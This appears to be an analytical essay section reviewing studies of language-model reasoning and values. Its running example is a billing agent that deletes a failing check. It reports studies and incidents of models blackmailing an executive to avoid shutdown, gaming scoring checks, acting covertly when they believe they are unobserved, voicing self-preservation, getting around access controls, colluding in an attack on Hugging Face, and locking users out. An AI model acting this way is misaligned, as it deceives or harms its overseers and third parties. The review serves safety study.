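Economists use public goods games to study cooperation. Suppose four players each have some money and can put it into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each dollar a player contributes produces two dollars for the group but returns only 50 cents to that player. Each player therefore does best by keeping the money and sharing what the others give, even though the group does best if everyone gives.

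Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play one round of this game. It contributed in 96 percent of 100 trials when it answered immediately, but in 33 percent when it worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also reduced cooperation, by about 58 percent.

The steps themselves may have encouraged selfishness. GPT-4o generated them from the original prompt, and in one trial the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model reasoning this way has already adopted a goal, so it isn't neutrally exploring what it values.

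Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, each with one version that reasoned and one that didn't. The table shows how many times out of 100 each version cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to help the other, even though helping leaves them worse off.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
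| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation fell in every pair, but GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than whether they reason. The Claude comparison is cleaner because the same model plays with extended thinking off and on, and its cooperation fell by only four and six points. But when Claude could give part of its money to another player, its average gift fell from 41 to 32 percent. Across the other games, the effect of reasoning on a model's willingness to punish selfish players varied by model family.

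When four copies of GPT-4o played ten rounds together, they earned 3,932 points on average, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then began to contribute less. An agent's reasoning can therefore affect the behaviour of agents that don't reason.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game with seven players and 15 rounds. The players could choose each round to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Each player's payoff before any rewards and punishments was

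payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6 × C / N

where c is the player's own contribution out of 20 tokens, C is the total contributed in that player's group and N is the number of players in it. If all seven joined the same group, each contributed token would return about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it.

The four conventional models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, all gave less, between 5.4 and 12.6. But o3-mini gave more as its reasoning setting increased, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning itself makes models selfish.

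The results for o3-mini were also mixed at the high setting. Its agents gave five tokens or fewer almost 30 percent of the time, which they never did at the medium setting. They earned the least of any model, which may be partly because they punished one another more often relative to the rewards they gave.

Every model in this study, including the conventional ones, had to justify its decisions in writing. The study therefore compares kinds of model, and can't show what happens when a model stops writing justifications. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also gave the models no goal, so each had to decide whether the task was to win, to help the group or to solve a puzzle about payoffs.

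Neither study asked the models whether they valued cooperation. If o1 would say on reflection that a player should keep the money in a single anonymous round, then it acts in line with its values when it keeps the money. These results are strongest as evidence against the hope that reasoning naturally leads to generous behaviour. They don't directly test the fifth premise, which is only about a model's own considered values.

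### Teaching a model what to reason about

Developers can also train a model to consult particular values as it reasons. In December 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment, in which they gave a model written safety rules and had it reason about which ones applied to a request. Another model selected good examples, and the researchers trained on these with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model had to recall the rules itself. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a judge with access to the rules approved.

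OpenAI used this method to train o1 and found that o1 resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than earlier models did, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Yet the same model contributed in only 20 of 100 public goods games. Its rules covered harmful requests and didn't require it to share money in a game, and a model can learn to reason carefully about one set of rules without learning to be generous elsewhere.

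Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, applied the method to agents with OpenAI in September 2025. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as lying about a task, secretly sabotaging it or hiding relevant information. Their rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the model to share its reasoning and intentions and to tell people when its principles conflicted. They then tested the trained models in more than 180 environments that differed from the training environments.

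| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These improvements are much larger than any in the studies of prompted reasoning. The behaviour is also close to what the billing agent might do at step 140, since deleting a check and reporting that the migration succeeded would be a covert action.

But the models often wrote that they might be taking a test of their alignment. When the researchers altered this reasoning, awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models suspecting they were being watched. An agent working on real billing records might see fewer signs of a test and misbehave more often than the table suggests.

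The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because both models reasoned before and after the new training. The table shows the effect of changing what the models had learned to consider. The training might also have improved choices the models made without writing out their reasoning first, as happened when Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles.

If the training works as intended, it gives the agent a habit of checking what is allowed. Because this habit comes from training rather than the length of the task, the agent should check in a five-step job as well as a 200-step one. But developers wrote the rules, so unless the model has come to endorse them, following them doesn't show that considered values govern the agent.

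### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Task | Reasoning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Gemma 3, Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemini 3 Flash | Dilemmas in which honesty is costly | Prompted for most, built-in for Gemini | More honest recommendations |
| Rakshit and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3 Flash | Personal advice | Four prompted steps | Further from stated values in three models, closer in Gemini |
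| Zhang and colleagues | Several, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 | Survey questions | Prompted | Small shifts in stated values |
| Li and Shirado | GPT-4o and four pairs of models | Games about cooperation and punishment | Prompted or built-in | Less cooperation |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Four conventional models, and OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series | Repeated public goods game | Built-in, with written justifications from all models | Reasoning models gave less, but o3-mini gave more at higher settings |
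| Guan and colleagues | OpenAI's o-series | Harmful and harmless requests | Trained on safety rules | Fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | Tests that tempt agents to act covertly | Trained on rules against deception | Far fewer covert actions |

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. Gemini 3 Flash did better with reasoning in both the honesty dilemmas and the test of stated values. Perhaps stronger models make better use of reasoning, but one model is not enough to establish that.

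The answer also depends on which standard a study uses. Qwen3 models became more honest with reasoning in one study, while another model from the same family moved further from its stated values in the other. A single model could show both results if it reasoned its way to an honest answer and then wrote advice that left out several of the ten values it had listed.

The idea that reasoning returns a model to its usual answer doesn't explain all the results. Honesty was the usual answer in the dilemmas, and reasoning made it more common. But GPT-4o usually cooperated when it answered immediately, and reasoning made it much less likely to cooperate. Someone defending this idea could reply that a common answer isn't always a stable one, but they would then need a way to identify the stable answer in advance.

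A better explanation may be that a model's reasoning builds on whichever question it considers first. In the honesty dilemmas, the question is what someone should do and the dishonest option is openly identified, so a model's list of pros and cons will probably include trust and fairness. The games describe payoffs, and a model that calculates them carefully will find that keeping the money earns more. None of these studies tested this explanation directly by varying the opening question while keeping the choice the same.

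If this is right, the instruction that every check must pass by morning could matter more than the amount of reasoning, because it gives the billing agent a goal and leaves it to find the means. An agent that starts by listing ways to make the check pass may reason as o1 did about the public goods game and conclude that deletion is the easiest. An agent that starts by asking what the check protects is more likely to consider the customers who would get the wrong bills.

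## Does this hold over long runs of agent work?

Most of those experiments gave a model a short prompt and a single choice. By step 140, the billing agent's context holds hours of its own commands, notes and mistakes, and the firm's instructions are far back in it. If the argument is right, honesty should influence this agent at least as much as one that has just started. The cleanest test would give an agent the same moral choice early and late in a job. None of the studies below does that, but they measure how consistently agents fail, how well they keep to a goal, and what they write before they break a rule.

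### Do agents fail the same way every time?

Suppose the firm runs the migration ten times from the same starting point. If the agent deletes the check in every run, something systematic leads it there. If it deletes the check in five runs, small random differences must be tipping the choice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They used a standard identity from statistics:

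error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if none of its mistakes are consistent.

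For example, the billing agent might face two questions, each in ten runs. A run scores 1 if the agent leaves the check alone and 0 if the agent deletes it.

| | Average score | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: deletes the check in 10 runs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Question 2: deletes the check in 5 runs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

Error-incoherence is 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. When outcomes are either right or wrong, this means that if you picked one of the 15 failures at random and ran that question again, the agent would have a 17 percent chance of getting it right.

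Now suppose further training makes the agent leave the check alone in nine of the ten runs on the first question. The total error falls from 1.5 to 0.6, but error-incoherence rises to 0.57. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even when the agent behaves much better, because its remaining failures are less consistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Their tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, and real software faults from the SWE-bench benchmark, where they recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed. They also asked the models about AI risk, such as how they would react to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and simpler versions gave similar results.

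Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Hard questions take longer, so a second comparison used attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially less consistent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one question about disconnection in nearly every attempt.

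Using larger models didn't reliably fix this. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models failed more consistently on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their systematic error (bias) shrank faster than their random error (variance).

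Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

### Inconsistent failures are not changing values

The result is weak evidence about whether an agent's values change during a job, because Hägele and colleagues compared the outcomes of separate runs, while drift happens within one run. An agent could care about honesty throughout and still make an arithmetic slip in a different place each time. Another agent could stop caring about honesty at step 100 in every run, and its failures would be consistent. Most of the tasks also had no moral content.

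The experiments also don't establish that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Uncertainty may instead cause a model to write more. The study provides some support for this. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget lets a model backtrack and correct itself more, but they didn't test this explanation.

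Averaging several attempts helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. But Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for agents that act in the world, because these agents usually can't restore the earlier state and try again. The firm could run the migration on ten copies of its database and compare the results, but it couldn't take back emails the agent had already sent to customers.

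A further limit, which matters more for the billing job, is that the right answer in these tasks was also what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that when developers train a model towards a badly specified objective, bias from that objective will come to dominate as the model improves. The instruction that every check must pass by morning is badly specified in much the same way. An agent that became very good at following it might delete the check in all ten runs.

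*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of several replies to the study on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper moves between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A commenter on that post asked how agents could be growing less coherent when METR's time horizons show them staying on task for longer. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can make far fewer errors while a larger share of those errors is inconsistent, as in the example above. But the commenter has a point about the name, because people who hear that agents are becoming "incoherent" will probably assume they are also becoming less capable of long work.

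*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results can't support conclusions about the models if a plausible hypothesis that has nothing to do with the models would predict the same results. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that a single number lumps together at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies. At the billing firm, for example, better notes would help an agent that forgets an instruction in some runs, but not one that remembers the instruction and can't decide whether to follow it.

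Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, defended the approach in a forum discussion. A critic had imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked whether its huge "incoherence" was supposed to be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in. He also expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the behaviour of very advanced systems better than thought experiments do. His answer is fair, but the critic's example is reassuring mostly because both numbers are so small, and a model with the same error-incoherence and a thousand times the error would not be reassuring.

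### Longer reasoning and self-preservation

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) had earlier looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. They compared reasoning lengths in two ways. First, they asked for more or less reasoning, for example by giving the model a budget of 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. Second, they did not specify a length, but collected five answers to each question and ranked them by the length of the reasoning.

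One trivial task was to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant mathematics added to the question. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning. With five distracting statements in the question, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest answers to 30 percent on its longest. Gema and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it often included the simple answer but then returned to the distraction.

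They also gave the models questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues had published in 2023 to reveal worrying attitudes. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. Other models showed different patterns.

This result complicates the argument. Perhaps a wish to keep running is one of Sonnet 4's considered values, and longer reflection brought it out. If so, deliberation worked as the argument describes, but few people would want an agent to have that value. Or the longer reasoning may have amplified a stray thought, as it did with the fruit, and the model would not stand by the answer if asked again. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Under either explanation, Sonnet 4 was answering questions about itself and had no opportunity to protect itself.

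If the first explanation is right, a longer run would reveal what the billing agent cares about. But a long job also accumulates a lot of distracting material, and under the second explanation the result would depend on what that material happened to be.

### Keeping to a goal for 100,000 tokens

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Some agents encountered competing goals in their environment. Others first had to pursue a different goal as a means to the main one, and the researchers checked whether they then returned to the main goal.

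Every agent drifted from its goal to some extent, and drifted more when it had to keep adapting over a long time or when the researchers put it under pressure. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a more elaborate scaffold, still kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Good engineering can therefore greatly reduce drift, at least over runs of that length.

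The likely mechanism is pattern-matching. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents become more prone to it as their context fills up, so they carry on doing what they have been doing. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors after reading their own earlier ones. The billing agent spends most of its night making checks pass. After 139 steps of this, the most natural next step is to make another check pass, even if the checks were meant to keep the bills correct.

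Newer agents resist pressure better, but they can inherit drift from weaker agents. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up from March 2026, used a simulated stock market where an agent had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. It reports that recent agents kept to this goal even when the researchers tried to push them away from it. But when the researchers started a stronger agent with the history of a weaker one that had already drifted, the stronger agent often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

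Lucassen and colleagues expected capable planners to step back and rebuild their plans when new information called for it, but these agents didn't. The result also suggests a risk when one model hands over to another. If a cheap model handles the first half of the migration and loosens two checks, a better model that takes over at step 100 may treat loosened checks as normal practice.

These experiments measure how well an agent sticks to an assigned goal, such as maximising a hedge fund's profit, which is not a value anyone holds on reflection. An agent that never drifted from the goal "make every check pass" would score perfectly on such a test, even though it would delete a failing check to meet that goal.

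### Writing that an act is wrong, then doing it

An agent can also recognise a moral problem, write it down and go ahead anyway. In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported such cases in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published by Anthropic. They gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

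The models often deliberated explicitly, writing that blackmail was unethical and then explaining why they would do it anyway. Instructions not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Lynch and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They had closed off the model's gentler options and put the damaging facts close together, where a model might take them as a cue. They knew of no such behaviour in real use. A model that recognises the scenario as a test may be playing the part that the story seems to call for. One result counts against that explanation. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Still, a scenario built to leave one effective move can't be used to estimate how often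 agents would make that move in ordinary work. It shows only that writing down a moral objection doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. The runs were also short, so they don't show how length affects behaviour.

A year later, in July 2026, a real case occurred on a far larger scale while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agent runs, many of them millions of tokens long. They published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

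The test helped set off the attack. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into by the one method the instructions allowed. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the scoring program, which they believed would read their records and fail any agent that had used another method. They put days of work into fooling this check, which OpenAI did not run.

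METR had AI models label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
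| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. But the two most common motives both served the task goal, and the first did so in a way the instructions ruled out.

The agents did think about authorisation. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 records and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. It found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the job. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In this very short but complete deliberation, the agent stated a limit, gave two reasons for crossing it and crossed it. METR found that ethical concerns rarely restricted what the agents did.

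It is less certain whether the agents here acted against a value they held on reflection. About 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and METR could not access it to ask follow-up questions. Nobody knows whether the model would have endorsed staying within its authority if someone had asked it calmly beforehand.

Other values did influence what the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the other agents. One had promised to run such an experiment and then hesitated. It weighed its large remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to many other agents, and decided to keep its promise, though METR couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. These moral considerations favoured the cheating. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration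 with other agents, which may explain their loyalty. If so, deliberation did bring a trained value into the choice, but that value was loyalty to the group, and it favoured actions the instructions didn't allow.

The other agents' messages probably mattered more than any agent's private reasoning. More than 90 percent of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack, and agents that arrived during it joined very quickly. This resembles the stock-market experiment, in which capable agents adopted the drift already in their context, though in the Hugging Face case the context came from hundreds of other agents at once.

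### Agents that held back

Incidents are a biased sample, because an agent that stops and reports a problem doesn't get news coverage. METR's records share this bias because they cover only agents that used the message board, so the 90 percent figure describes agents that had already broken one rule. Of the tens of thousands of agents left out, some may have honestly given up on an impossible task, but many probably never found the board.

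Even within this group, a few agents held back after reasoning about what to do. One worked out that another agent was uploading harmful files, called this malicious and decided to stay out. A second had gained the power to shut down Hugging Face's machines. It wrote that doing so would pose huge ethical risks and, as far as METR knows, it refrained, but it kept exploring the company's systems. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, wondered whether this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for permission. It dropped the idea after one of them objected that the email would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access.

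These cases fit the fifth premise well. In each, an agent noticed that a value was at stake, wrote about it and then did less harm than it could have. But METR reports only a handful of such cases among about 1,300 records, and in the second and third, the agents held back from one step of an attack but otherwise continued it.

METR's search found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none of them did. According to the AI model that reviewed these cases, some agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to report and didn't look for one, and some treated the message board as the proper authority. The billing agent could report more easily because its firm has staff it can write to. An agent with an easy way to report might do so more often, and the Hugging Face records don't rule that out.

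To read the records, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The researchers found that it often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically, so some deceptive behaviour may look more innocent in the report than it was.

An agent can also give moral concerns too much weight. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes tests in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had instructions to take initiative and the necessary tools, it often took drastic steps, such as locking the users out of their systems or emailing journalists and the police. The model put a moral concern ahead of its task, but an agent can misread evidence. A billing agent that reported its employer for fraud over a currency error would do a great deal of harm. These tests didn't compare the model with and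 without reasoning, so they don't show that deliberation produced the reports.

### Persistence and forgotten instructions

A week after Hugging Face cut off the last of the attackers, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an account of another long-running model that it had been using internally. It describes what changed once agents could work for hours or days. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways around it.

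In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal chat, but the contest's rules called for submitting them to a public website, and the model followed those rules. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its work publicly. Earlier models had also tried to make the submission but gave up.

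That comparison changes how we should interpret the good behaviour of older agents. They stopped because they ran out of ideas, and nothing in the account suggests that they had weighed the instruction and decided to respect it. If the billing agent leaves the check alone because it can't work out how to delete it, a more capable successor may delete it without valuing honesty any less.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when an automatic control blocked it, the model found a way around the control. It hid none of this, writing in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was avoiding the control. Its deliberation was readable and accurate, but it considered only how to get the solutions, not whether it should.

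OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. Forgetting may explain part of what looks like drift, and it is a simpler explanation than a change of values. An agent that has lost track of the firm's rule against removing checks can't follow it. The task goal is harder to forget than a rule about honesty, because every failed check reminds the agent of the goal, while it may get no reminder of the rule.

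After OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions, the model stayed aligned through longer runs. The company also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. In a replay of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It gives no rates for these results, and it was judging its own model in limited internal use.

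Herd predicted that agents on long jobs would start to question their main goals. The agents in these accounts seldom did. They questioned their methods, their instructions and the scoring program, but kept pursuing the goal. So far, longer tasks appear to strengthen the task goal more than considered values. Developers train agents to persist because long jobs need it, and persistence helps an agent get past rules as well as software faults. Considered values had more influence where training had strengthened them or another agent objected at the right moment, and neither of these results from a longer job. A longer migration gives the billing agent more time to find a way around the failed check, but the firm would have to remind it what the check is for.
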